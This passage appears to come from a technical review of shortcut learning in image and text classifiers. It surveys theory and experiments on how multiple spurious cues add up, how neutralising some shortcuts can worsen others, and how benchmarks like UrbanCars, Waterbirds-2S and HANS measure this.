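In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive that the loss on an example rises at the start of training exactly when the shortcuts that point to the wrong label outweigh the core feature and the remaining shortcuts combined. A shortcut's weight is its strength multiplied by 2α − 1, where α is the share of training examples in which it agrees with the label. If a core feature and two shortcuts are equally strong, and each shortcut agrees with the label in 80% of training examples, then each shortcut has 0.6 times the core feature's weight. In that case, the loss rises at first if both shortcuts point to the wrong label, but not if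 only one does.

The result assumes a very wide network in which a separate subnetwork handles each cue and the outputs add. Fazla and Hashemi also describe the shortcuts as independent, but the calculation uses only each shortcut's own agreement with the label, so shortcuts add up at this stage even if they are copies of each other. In the worked example, the first step of logistic regression from zero moves the three weights in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.6. The two shortcuts together therefore outweigh the core feature at first, even if they are copies, and only further training corrects this.

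Copies of a shortcut also add up when the training data contain no exceptions. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses this case alongside ordinary logistic regression. If every cue is always right in training, the log-odds weights are infinite, and gradient descent instead tends towards the max-margin solution. Suppose each cue takes a fixed positive value when it points to "positive" and minus that value otherwise. Multiplying each training example by its label then gives the same list of values every time. The max-margin weights are proportional to that list, so each cue's contribution is proportional to its value squared. With a core value of 1 and two shortcut values of 0.8, the contributions are proportional to 1, 0.64 and 0.64. The core feature outweighs either shortcut alone, but the two shortcuts together outweigh the core feature, even though each is a perfect copy of the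 other in the training data.

| Condition | A cue's contribution | Do copies add? |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Strength × (2α − 1) | Yes |
| Logistic regression, fully trained on noisy data | log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) for independent cues | No |
| Max-margin solution on noiseless data | Squared size of the cue | Yes |

Overlap thus protects a classifier only if the training data contain examples in which the shortcuts fail and training continues long enough for the classifier to learn from those examples.

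### Neutralising some of the shortcuts

Developers can weaken a shortcut by editing the training inputs, for instance by giving each photographed bird a random background. Alavi studies what happens when they do this for some shortcuts and miss others. In the model, an edit replaces the shortcut with a random value that has no connection to the label, so its weight becomes log(0.5/0.5) = 0. The paper measures accuracy on flip groups in which the core feature is right. The classifier is then correct on a group exactly when this margin is positive:

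core weight + remaining shortcuts that are right − remaining shortcuts that are wrong.

"Remaining" means not neutralised. The rule holds for logistic regression with log-odds weights and for the max-margin solution with squared sizes. In both cases, the edits must randomise all the chosen shortcuts at once, and the model must be trained only on edited inputs. The logistic case also requires the shortcuts to be independent.

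Worst-group accuracy never falls as developers neutralise more shortcuts. The group in which every remaining shortcut is wrong has the lowest margin, which equals the core weight minus the sum of the remaining shortcuts' weights. Neutralising a shortcut removes its weight from that sum. Once the core weight exceeds the sum, every group is correct, so developers need not find every shortcut. The smallest set they can neutralise to reach that point consists of the heaviest shortcuts. In the worked example, neutralising either shortcut is enough, because the core weight of 2.20 exceeds the remaining shortcut's weight of 1.39. Test accuracy then falls from 92.8% to 90.0%, while accuracy on inputs where both shortcuts are wrong rises from 0% to 90%.

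Individual groups can still get worse. When a shortcut points to a group's true label, neutralising it lowers the group's margin by the shortcut's weight. The group goes from correct to incorrect exactly when its original margin was positive and no larger than that weight. Alavi proposes this as a mechanism for the Whac-a-Mole effect, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another.

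One of the paper's examples has a core feature that is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts that are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. Their weights are 1.39, 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41, respectively. The table gives each group's margin, which is negative when the classifier is wrong.

| Shortcuts that are wrong | None neutralised | First neutralised | First and second neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
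| None | 6.73 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| First | 0.84 | 3.78 | 1.79 |
| Second | 2.74 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| Third | 5.92 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| First and second | −3.15 | −0.20 | 1.79 |
| First and third | 0.03 | 2.97 | 0.98 |
| Second and third | 1.93 | −1.01 | 0.98 |
| All three | −3.96 | −1.01 | 0.98 |

Neutralising the strongest shortcut increases the number of failing groups from two to four. The two newly failing groups had margins of 2.74 and 1.93, so losing 2.94 made both margins negative. The lowest margin still rises from −3.96 to −1.01, and if the second shortcut is also neutralised, every group is classified correctly.

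Test accuracy falls as the lowest margin rises. On unedited test data, the three classifiers score 96.2%, 88.0% and 80.0%. The first follows the majority of the core feature and the two stronger shortcuts, the second always follows the second shortcut, and the third always follows the core feature. A developer who kept only changes that raised test accuracy would reject both changes that raise the lowest margin.

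### Simulations and edits that go wrong

Alavi checked the rule by fitting logistic regression to simulated data with three or five shortcuts. With 100,000 training examples, the rule and the fitted classifier disagreed on 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, all of them close to a tie. With 1,000 examples, they disagreed on 3.8%.

Another set of simulations covered 200 random cases with three shortcuts, trying every possible choice of which shortcut to neutralise next. This gave 19,200 comparisons, and the rule correctly predicted whether a group's accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of them. It predicted 813 drops, and 98.4% of those occurred.

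The results depend on editing every training input. When half the inputs were edited, only 35% of the predicted drops occurred. Partial editing leaves some of the shortcut's accidental support in place, so the classifier still partly relies on it. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time in the original data is still right about 70% of the time when half the inputs are edited, so it keeps a weight of about 0.85.

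Edits can also damage the core feature. An automatic editor might change the bird along with the background, while the training label stays the same. If this happens in a share δ of the edited examples, the probability that the core feature is right changes from *p* to *p* − δ(2*p* − 1). In the worked example with one shortcut neutralised, the core feature's reliability has to stay above the other shortcut's 80%, so the damage must affect fewer than 12.5% of examples. With both neutralised, it must affect fewer than 50%.

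Damaged examples do far more harm when the data are otherwise noiseless. In one simulation, a single damaged example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, because the classifier fitted that example by relying on the remaining shortcuts. A strong enough penalty on large weights prevented this drop.

These simulations draw their data from the model that the theorems assume. They confirm the algebra and show how much data the rule needs, but they don't test whether the rule describes deep networks. Alavi's image experiments address that question.

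*Peel, Don't Whack* is a single-author preprint. Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theoretical model, formulate the claims, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments and interpret the results, and that an AI model reviewed the proofs. Readers can check much of the theory. The log-odds sum follows from Bayes' rule, the claim about the worst group from a subtraction, and the condition for a group to fail from comparing its margin with one weight. Readers can reproduce the 24 margins in the table with a calculator. It takes more mathematics to show that logistic regression has no other solution and that gradient descent tends to the max-margin solution, though the latter is an established result from 2018. Confirming the simulation counts would require rerunning the code.

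### When more shortcuts raise average accuracy

In the worked example, a second independent shortcut lowers accuracy under shift. But Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that using many different shortcuts can improve average out-of-distribution accuracy. They study ensembles, which combine several trained models, for instance by averaging their outputs.

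Their illustration has three labels: dog, cow and camel. One model relies on the animal's shape and the background, another on its shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model scores dog 0.4 and cow 0.6, because cows stood on grass in the training data. The second scores dog 0.4 and camel 0.6, because camels had brown fur. Both are wrong, but their average scores are 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for cow and camel, so the ensemble is right. With only two labels, averaging couldn't correct the errors, because both models would favour the same wrong label.

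In the paper's theoretical model, all features carry equal weight and each shortcut's link to the label breaks with probability *p*, after which the shortcut points to a random class. For a classifier with *c* core features and *s* shortcuts, average OOD accuracy rises with

((1 − *p*)*s* + *c*)/√*s*.

Combining two such classifiers that share no features doubles both the number of core features, *c*, and the number of shortcuts, *s*, which multiplies this quantity by √2. If only *s* grows, the quantity falls until *s* reaches *c*/(1 − *p*), then rises. With 5 core features and *p* = 0.9, adding shortcuts lowers accuracy until there are 50 of them. The paper reports an exception consistent with this, in which adding a model that had learned no core features made the ensemble worse than the better model alone.

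Lin and colleagues tested the idea on digit images with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the label perfectly in training. At *p* = 0.7, two networks reached 71.1% and 71.8% OOD accuracy, and their ensemble reached 78.6%. At *p* = 0.9, the networks reached 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble reached 29.3%. With a single shortcut instead of 32, the ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the individual networks, because both had learned the same shortcut.

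These figures are averages over shifts in which the shortcuts break independently, whereas the additive rule concerns particular groups. In the group where every shortcut is wrong, adding shortcuts lowers the margin unless the core weight also grows. According to the paper, ensembles may still fail in the worst case. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on whether shortcuts break separately or together in deployment. A move to a new hospital or website might break them together.

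### What test data cannot identify

All these calculations assume that we know which cue is the core feature, but test data alone cannot establish that. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with two cues that are independent given the label, one right 75% of the time and the other 85%. Both are right on 63.75% of examples, only the first on 11.25%, only the second on 21.25%, and neither on 3.75%.

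Two different causal models produce exactly these frequencies when the data come equally from two environments:

- The first cue is the core feature and is right 75% of the time in both environments. The second is a shortcut that is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- The second cue is the core feature and is right 85% of the time in both. The first is a shortcut that is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

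Once the environments are mixed, no amount of data can distinguish the causal models. The best classifier for the mixture follows the second cue and has 85% test accuracy. Suppose the shortcut is right only 10% of the time in deployment. If the first model is true, the classifier's accuracy falls to 10%, and if the second is true, it stays at 85%.

Lin and colleagues prove that for any mixed data of the kind they consider, another causal model fits equally well and has different core features. Alavi gives a sharper version for one core feature and one shortcut. Swapping the two features' roles leaves the inputs in the flip group unchanged but reverses their labels. Any classifier's accuracies on that group under the two models therefore add up to 100%, so a classifier that scores 90% under one model scores 10% under the other.

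The 2022 paper also tested the limit on two datasets of coloured digits. The core feature was the digit's shape in one dataset and its colour in the other. In the OOD data, the shortcut was right 10% of the time. EIIL, one of the methods in the table, infers environments from a biased model. IRM is given the true environment labels and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

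| Method | Environment labels | OOD accuracy, shape is core | OOD accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Without environment labels, each method did well on one dataset and badly on the other. EIIL's good result came from a built-in assumption that happened to suit the first dataset. Many methods described as removing shortcuts without extra information depend on a similar assumption, such as that the model learns the shortcut first.

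Environment labels remove the ambiguity in this example because the core feature is equally reliable in every environment and the shortcut is not. Lin and colleagues show that other recorded information, such as the time or place of collection, can serve the same purpose under certain conditions. The shortcut's reliability has to vary with that information. If the shortcut is equally reliable at every recorded time and place, separating the data by time and place doesn't help tell the two causal models apart.

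## Experiments with planted shortcuts in images

In a planted-shortcut experiment, researchers choose the cues, decide how often each one agrees with the label, and insert them into the training images. They therefore know which cue is the core feature, which test data alone can't show. They train a classifier as usual, then test it on every combination of right and wrong cues, including combinations that barely occur in training.

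By planting cues in images, researchers can show that a cue causes a classifier's prediction to change. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" when a corner patch is white and "cat" when the patch is black, the patch caused the change, because nothing else differs. These experiments can't show how often ordinary datasets contain combinations of shortcuts, because the researchers set the number of cues, their strength and their independence. They may also pick cues because networks respond to them. For one experiment, Alavi tried six visibility settings because networks ignored some of the fainter cues.

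### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

Most earlier benchmarks had a single shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, which has two. Each image has a car in the centre, a photographed scene behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The shortcuts are the background, for example an alley or a forest road, and the extra object, for example a fire hydrant or a cow.

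Each shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, independently of the other. Both are therefore right in 90.25% of images, only the background is wrong in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both are wrong in 0.25%, which is 20 images in a training set of 8,000.

The test images contain every combination equally often. To compute test accuracy, Li and colleagues weight the accuracy on each group by its share of the training data. They then define three gaps, each of which is the accuracy on some of the images minus test accuracy:

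- the background gap, for images in which only the background is wrong;
- the object gap, for images in which only the object is wrong;
- the combined gap, for images in which both are wrong.

They added these measures because worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images in which both shortcuts are wrong, and so misses changes elsewhere.

After standard training, ResNet-50, a common image network, had a test accuracy of 97.6%. Accuracy was 82.3% with only the background wrong (a gap of −15.3 points), 86.4% with only the object wrong (−11.2) and 28.4% with both wrong (−69.2). The combined gap is much larger than the sum of the other two. The additive rule predicts this if the car usually outweighs one shortcut but not two. From these figures, accuracy would be about 74% in a place where all four combinations were equally common, and about 34% in one where each shortcut pointed the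 wrong way 95% of the time.

### Narrowing one gap and widening another

Li and colleagues tested four families of mitigation, which differ in how much the developer must know about the shortcuts. The table gives selected results in percentage points.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
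| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| CF+F augmentation | 96.8 | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both sets of labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for one pass | 95.5 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for two passes | 95.5 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
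| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

General augmentation and regularisation methods require no knowledge of the shortcuts. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another, more than halved the object gap but nearly tripled the background gap. AugMix, which combines several random distortions, narrowed the background gap to −10.3 but widened the object gap slightly, to −12.1. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, had little effect on any gap. Two methods avoided trading one gap for another. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, narrowed all three gaps a little. A penalty on large outputs narrowed the object gap to −3.6 and left the background gap almost unchanged.

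Targeted augmentation edits the shortcuts themselves. CF+F, the only such method in the comparison, closed the object gap and widened the background gap by less than a point.

Other methods use labels that record the shortcut in each training image. GroupDRO, for example, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. All four methods of this kind narrowed all three gaps when they had labels for both shortcuts, but their test accuracy fell to between 71.1% and 91.6%. When they had labels for only one shortcut, all four narrowed that shortcut's gap and widened the other. The most extreme case was a method that discards images until the groups are equal in size, which closed the object gap but widened the background gap from −15.4 to −60.2.

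The last family tries to infer the shortcut labels from a model's behaviour early in training, and the result depends on which point in training it uses. After one pass through the data, the standard model's predictions on balanced images matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL and a similar method, JTT, therefore narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap when they used the model from the first pass, and did the reverse with the model from the second. DebiAN, which updates its estimate of the shortcuts throughout training, changed all three gaps by less than a point.

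Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble, a method that trains a separate final layer for each kind of edit and combines the layers' outputs according to the kind of change it detects in the input. It narrowed all three gaps with little loss of test accuracy, but the developer must know both shortcuts in advance.

### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, and ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of them, compared with 76% of images overall. To test for the same effect in other images, the researchers laid a similar transparent watermark over the whole validation set and called the result ImageNet-W.

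ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%, compared with an average drop of 10.7 points across all the models tested. On the carton photographs, its accuracy rose by 40 points, which is good evidence that it treats the watermark as a sign of a carton. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop, though, because the average probability ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, and text across the middle of a picture can also obscure the object.

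Models with more parameters or more training data generally lost less accuracy. One large model, pretrained on 3.6 billion images, lost 3.1 points. CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, lost between 3.6 and 4.9 points, and its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points. LAION, a web dataset used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains images of cartons with watermarks.

ImageNet models also rely on texture and background. Li and colleagues measured reliance on texture as the accuracy lost when a style-transfer program replaces an image's texture, and reliance on background as the accuracy lost when objects appear on backgrounds from images of random classes. They then retrained ResNet-50's final layer on images edited to counter one shortcut at a time. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and smaller is better.

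| Images used for retraining | Watermark loss | Gain on cartons | Texture loss | Background loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark added at random | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture changed | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background changed | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| All three, in a Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each edit reduced reliance on its own shortcut but made at least one other figure worse. Li and colleagues suggest that changing the texture can leave the watermark as visible as before, or more so. These side effects are much smaller than those on UrbanCars, however. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a rise from 30 to 36 points on cartons amounts to three images. The background losses increased by less than half a point.

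Pretrained models showed larger trade-offs. One pretrained vision transformer, given a new final layer, lost 19.8 points on artistic renditions of objects, compared with 50.4 for the same architecture trained only on ImageNet, but it lost more on backgrounds (10.4 points, compared with 5.4). CLIP was an exception, as its larger version did better than an ImageNet-trained model of similar size on every shortcut measure, though it was less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

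### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs

Li and colleagues documented the trade-off but left a theory of it to later work. Alavi tested the additive rule as an explanation, using 8,000 small photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has four shortcuts: a white or black corner patch, a red or blue tint, a green or magenta border, and faint horizontal or vertical stripes. Each shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. Alavi trained five networks from scratch for each of the 16 possible choices of which shortcuts to neutralise, then tested every network on all 16 flip groups.

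With no shortcut neutralised, test accuracy was 99.2% and worst-group accuracy was 0.0%. A classifier could reach that test accuracy without using the animal, because a rule that followed the majority of the four shortcuts, and guessed when they were tied, would be right on 99.3% of test images. With all four neutralised, test accuracy fell to 73.0% and worst-group accuracy rose to 70.9%.

To check whether the shortcuts' effects add up, Alavi flipped one shortcut at a time and recorded how far the margin moved on each image, then added these movements to predict accuracy on images with several wrong shortcuts. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the measured accuracies (R² = 0.996). The additive rule derived for linear classifiers therefore also closely describes this deep network, at least for four visually separate cues that fail independently.

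The rule also predicted most of the effects of neutralising one more shortcut. Of 512 such comparisons, 72.5% showed a statistically significant change in a group's accuracy, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. Where the newly neutralised shortcut had been right and a remaining shortcut was wrong, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

Two of the theory's predictions failed. The first was that once every wrong shortcut in a group has been neutralised, neutralising the others makes no difference to accuracy on that group. Accuracy on such groups fell by 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was neutralised. The prediction assumes that the core feature points to the right label, but the network misclassifies the animal in about a quarter of the photographs, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting some of those errors. The second prediction was that accuracy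 would collapse sharply once too many edits replaced the animal without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy declined gradually, from 73.3% with no such edits to 54.7% when they made up 30% of the total.

Methods that use group labels did much worse than neutralising the shortcuts. GroupDRO, one such method, reached 34.4% worst-group accuracy. These methods need training examples in which the shortcuts fail, and all four fail together in only about one image in 160,000. Retraining only the final layer on edited images reached 19.0%, because the earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals.

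### How redundant shortcuts hide from single-cue tests

A common way to look for a shortcut is to change one cue and count how many of the classifier's answers change. Alavi showed that this method can fail when there are many shortcuts. Alavi added four more cues to the cat and dog photographs: another corner patch, a central dot, a stripe and a checkerboard texture. Each of the eight cues agreed with the label 95% of the time. Test accuracy was 99.9%, and worst-group accuracy was again 0.0%.

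Randomising any one of the eight cues changed at most 1.3% of the answers, because the other seven together outweighed it. A test based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, only the first corner patch in another, and all eight in the remaining one.

A test based on the margin found all eight shortcuts in every run. A wrong cue reduces the margin even when it doesn't change the answer, which is also why single flips predicted accuracy well in the four-shortcut experiment. The search took two or three rounds, and the network was retrained after each round. Worst-group accuracy then reached 71.2%, about the same as the 68.6% reached when Alavi neutralised all eight shortcuts directly.

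Neutralising only the four original shortcuts lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on images in which only new shortcuts were wrong. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and improved in none. Accuracy on images in which only original shortcuts were wrong rose from 98.0% to 100.0%, and test accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The change would therefore look almost completely successful to a developer who knew about only the original four shortcuts.

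### Birds with a background and a watermark

The cat and dog networks were trained from random weights on images with a weak core feature. Alavi also tested a more realistic case, Waterbirds-2S, which uses bird photographs and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The background agrees with the label in 95% of images, and a semi-transparent "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark agrees with it in 90%.

After standard training, test accuracy was 98.9%. Accuracy was 91.9% when only the background was wrong, 97.3% when only the watermark was wrong and 66.5% when both were. Neutralising one shortcut had opposite effects on different groups:

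- With the background neutralised, accuracy on images with only the watermark wrong fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, while worst-group accuracy rose to 93.4%.
- With the watermark neutralised, accuracy on images with only the background wrong fell from 91.9% to 86.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose to 85.8%.

With both shortcuts neutralised, worst-group accuracy was 98.2% and test accuracy was 98.5%. Removing the shortcuts barely reduced test accuracy here, because the bird alone is enough to identify the label. Retraining only the final layer worked much better than it did on the cats and dogs, reaching 95.7% worst-group accuracy, because the pretrained network already represented the birds well.

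The theory overestimated the classifier's tolerance here for bad edits, which swap the bird but keep the label. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10% of images with only the background neutralised and 50% with both shortcuts neutralised. But with only the background neutralised, bad edits in 5% of images reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had assumed equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, but waterbirds make up 21% of the data. Correcting for this lowers the limits to 3% and 21%, which fit the results. Alavi made the correction after seeing the failure, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

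The high worst-group accuracies also depend on exact edits, which were possible because the researcher had assembled the images from separate layers. With edits from an image generator, worst-group accuracy was only 78.9%. The generator rarely damaged the birds, but it often failed to change the background and never changed the watermark. Developers who work with ordinary photographs have no separate layers, so their results may be closer to 78.9%.

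### When one group loses and the worst case improves

The Waterbirds-2S results fit the additive rule because each edit removed a helpful cue from one group and a misleading cue from the group in which both shortcuts were wrong.

The same pattern appears in the UrbanCars results if we convert the gaps to accuracies. Li and colleagues tested four methods twice, once with labels for the background only and once with labels for the object only. In all eight tests, the gap for the unlabelled shortcut widened, but the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of right and wrong shortcuts rose.

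CutMix is an exception because it also lowered accuracy in the worst case, where both shortcuts are wrong, from 28.4% to 10.1%. This doesn't contradict the theory, which covers edits that make a shortcut random, because CutMix mixes parts of images without separating the shortcuts from the car. In the eight-shortcut experiment, neutralising four shortcuts left worst-group accuracy at 0.0%. This is also consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the worst case will not get worse.

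Which classifier is better therefore depends on which shortcuts fail in deployment. Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars and trained new models on it, with the following results.

| Images | Standard training | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.5% | 92.2% |
| Only the background wrong | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| Only the object wrong | 88.4% | 75.8% |
| Both wrong | 37.1% | 75.7% |

If the object became random in deployment while the background stayed 95% reliable, these figures imply that standard training would be about 92% accurate and JTT about 84%. If both became random, standard training would be about 79% accurate and JTT about 84%. Neither test accuracy nor worst-group accuracy would be enough to choose between them without some idea of what will change in deployment.

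The trade-off can be avoided. Neutralising both shortcuts with exact edits gave 97.3% test accuracy, with no gap larger than 2.1 points. ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that retrains the final layer without shortcut labels, kept all three gaps within about 3 points at 94.3% test accuracy. No method without knowledge of the shortcuts did as well in the 2022 comparison.

### Natural images and vision-language models

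Experiments with planted shortcuts don't show how often several shortcuts occur together in ordinary data. Achara, Manickam and colleagues looked for multiple shortcuts in five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and tissue slides, in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026). For each image, they compared the regions that mattered to three models: the classifier being audited, a model that predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex, and a model trained for the original task on data balanced by that attribute. They treated overlap between the first two models' regions, beyond what the balanced model could explain, as evidence of a shortcut.

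The researchers found several recurring spatial patterns within a single dataset, and error rates differed between the patterns. This suggests that one average map of a classifier's shortcuts can hide important variation. It is weaker evidence that the classifiers use several distinct shortcuts, because the same cue can appear in different parts of different images, and K-means, one of the two grouping methods, always returns as many groups as the researchers request.

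Larger pretrained models rely less on planted shortcuts but still rely on them. Alavi trained six pretrained networks on Waterbirds-2S, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for the smallest to 85.4% for the largest, a version of CLIP. Neutralising both shortcuts raised all six to between 97.1% and 99.4%. CLIP can also classify images without further training, by comparing them with written descriptions of the labels. The wording of these descriptions alone can introduce a shortcut. The largest version reached 83.5% worst-group accuracy when the descriptions named species and 34.5% when they mentioned habitats.

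More recent vision-language models answer free-form questions about images, so shortcuts can appear in the question as well as the image. *GridVQA-X* (2026) generates test questions that isolate background shortcuts and keyword shortcuts, in which a word such as a colour or an object's name suggests a likely answer. It is designed to evaluate methods for explaining a model's answers, which is easier when researchers know which cues the data contain.

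*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about real-world images and found that even the strongest often relied on spurious correlations. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved their performance on kinds of spurious correlation that the examples did not include. In the eight-shortcut experiment, by contrast, neutralising four shortcuts made the network do worse on the other four. The results may differ because large pretrained models already represent the relevant objects well and can learn to use more of the scene, whereas the small network had little to rely on besides the remaining shortcuts. No experiment described here tests that explanation directly.

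## Experiments with shortcuts in text classifiers

Researchers who plant shortcuts in images choose how many to plant, but ordinary text already contains thousands of possible shortcuts. Almost any word can be more common with one label than another, and a single review may contain hundreds of words. Some experiments therefore look for shortcuts already in the data, while others plant them so that their effects are easier to separate.

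### Hiding the core feature

One test for shortcuts removes the core feature from the input and measures how well a classifier still does. In natural language inference, the label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so the hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal it. Gururangan et al. and Poliak et al. ran this test in 2018, and classifiers given only the hypothesis did considerably better than chance on MultiNLI. The test can't detect a shortcut that involves both sentences, such as overlapping words.

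Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, removed much more of the input, keeping only the stop words (very common words such as "and", "of" and "the") and shuffling them. They then fine-tuned BERT, which means they continued training the pretrained model, on labelled examples of this shuffled text. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

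| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Sum of stop-word weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 66.9% | 63.1% | 57.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| SST film reviews | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Emotions in tweets | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |

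The last column comes from an additive classifier in which each stop word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive training examples to its frequency in negative ones. Most of these weights are small, but a long review contains many stop words, so together they can predict the label fairly well.

Some of this accuracy may be legitimate, because the standard list of stop words that Liusie and colleagues used includes "no", "not" and "very", which carry some information about sentiment. The BoolQ result is harder to explain this way, since BERT did almost as well on shuffled stop words as on the full question and passage.

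A classifier that can read the whole text doesn't necessarily use every cue that predicts the label. Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on complete IMDB reviews and then tested it on shuffled stop words alone, where its accuracy was 57.7%. The same kind of network without pretraining reached 60.0%. On tweets, the unpretrained network's predictions still followed the stop-word pattern of the film reviews, while BERT's did so only mildly.

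### Word overlap and the HANS test

In inference datasets, a hypothesis that repeats the words of its premise usually follows from it. But "The pilot thanked the lawyer" doesn't follow from "The lawyer thanked the pilot", even though the words are identical. HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, contains 30,000 sentence pairs that show whether a classifier relies on word overlap. Half the pairs are entailments, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores 50%.

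In *MiMu*, BERT reached 84.2% accuracy on MultiNLI's test data after standard training but only 61.5% on HANS. *MiMu* proposes a method that doesn't require developers to identify the shortcuts. It first trains a classifier with an extra penalty on confident mistakes, then trains a second classifier to imitate the first while randomly masking parts of its attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes. Accuracy rose to 70.7% on HANS and fell by one point on MultiNLI. HANS scores can vary considerably between training runs, so a gain of nine points from one comparison is only moderate evidence that the method helps.

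The paper also tested the method on classifying whether two questions are duplicates. The OOD data came from PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing.

| Training method | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.2% | 23.2% |
| Reweighting, with the overlap cue known | 89.2% | 50.6% |
| MiMu | 69.8% | 54.6% |

MiMu more than doubled accuracy on the non-duplicates but lowered it by 15 points on the duplicates. The additive rule predicts this pattern, because overlap points to the right label on duplicates and the wrong one on non-duplicates. If both kinds of pair were equally common, MiMu's accuracy would be 62.2%, compared with 69.9% for reweighting. HANS and PAWS both mainly test forms of overlap, so the text results don't show how well MiMu handles several different shortcuts.

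### Thousands of word cues at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith, in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023), studied what happens when a dataset contains thousands of word cues that point to different labels. They chose two tasks, natural language inference and duplicate question detection, in which no single word should determine the label. For inference they used SNLI, MultiNLI and QNLI (which asks whether a sentence answers a question), and for duplicate detection they used questions from Quora. The word "nobody" is one such cue in SNLI, where 2,368 of the training examples containing it are contradictions and only 13 are not.

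To test whether a classifier had learned such associations, they selected the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, leaving out stop words. They then sorted the test examples containing these words into two sets. An example belongs to the "usual" set if it has the label that the word usually accompanies, and to the "unusual" set if it has a different label. An example with several of these words can belong to both sets.

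If the classifier doesn't rely on the words, its errors should be spread evenly between the sets. A permutation test calculates the p-value, which is the probability that accuracy on the usual set would be at least as high as observed if the errors were distributed between the sets at random. For RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, the p-value was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ on SNLI and the Quora questions in all three training runs. On QNLI, it ranged from 0.0057 to 0.053, which is much weaker evidence of bias.

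Serrano and colleagues then tried to remove the associations by giving some training examples more weight. They looked for weights that would make every word occurring in at least 100 examples equally common with every label. The table shows the average imbalance in percentage points. Imbalance is the difference between a label's share of the examples containing a word or word pair and the share it would have without any association.

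| Dataset | Words included | Word imbalance, before and after | Word-pair imbalance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 → 4.0 | 5.9 → 12.2 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 → 1.2 | 13.4 → 17.3 |
| Quora questions | 4,386 | 15.4 → 4.7 | 21.5 → 22.4 |

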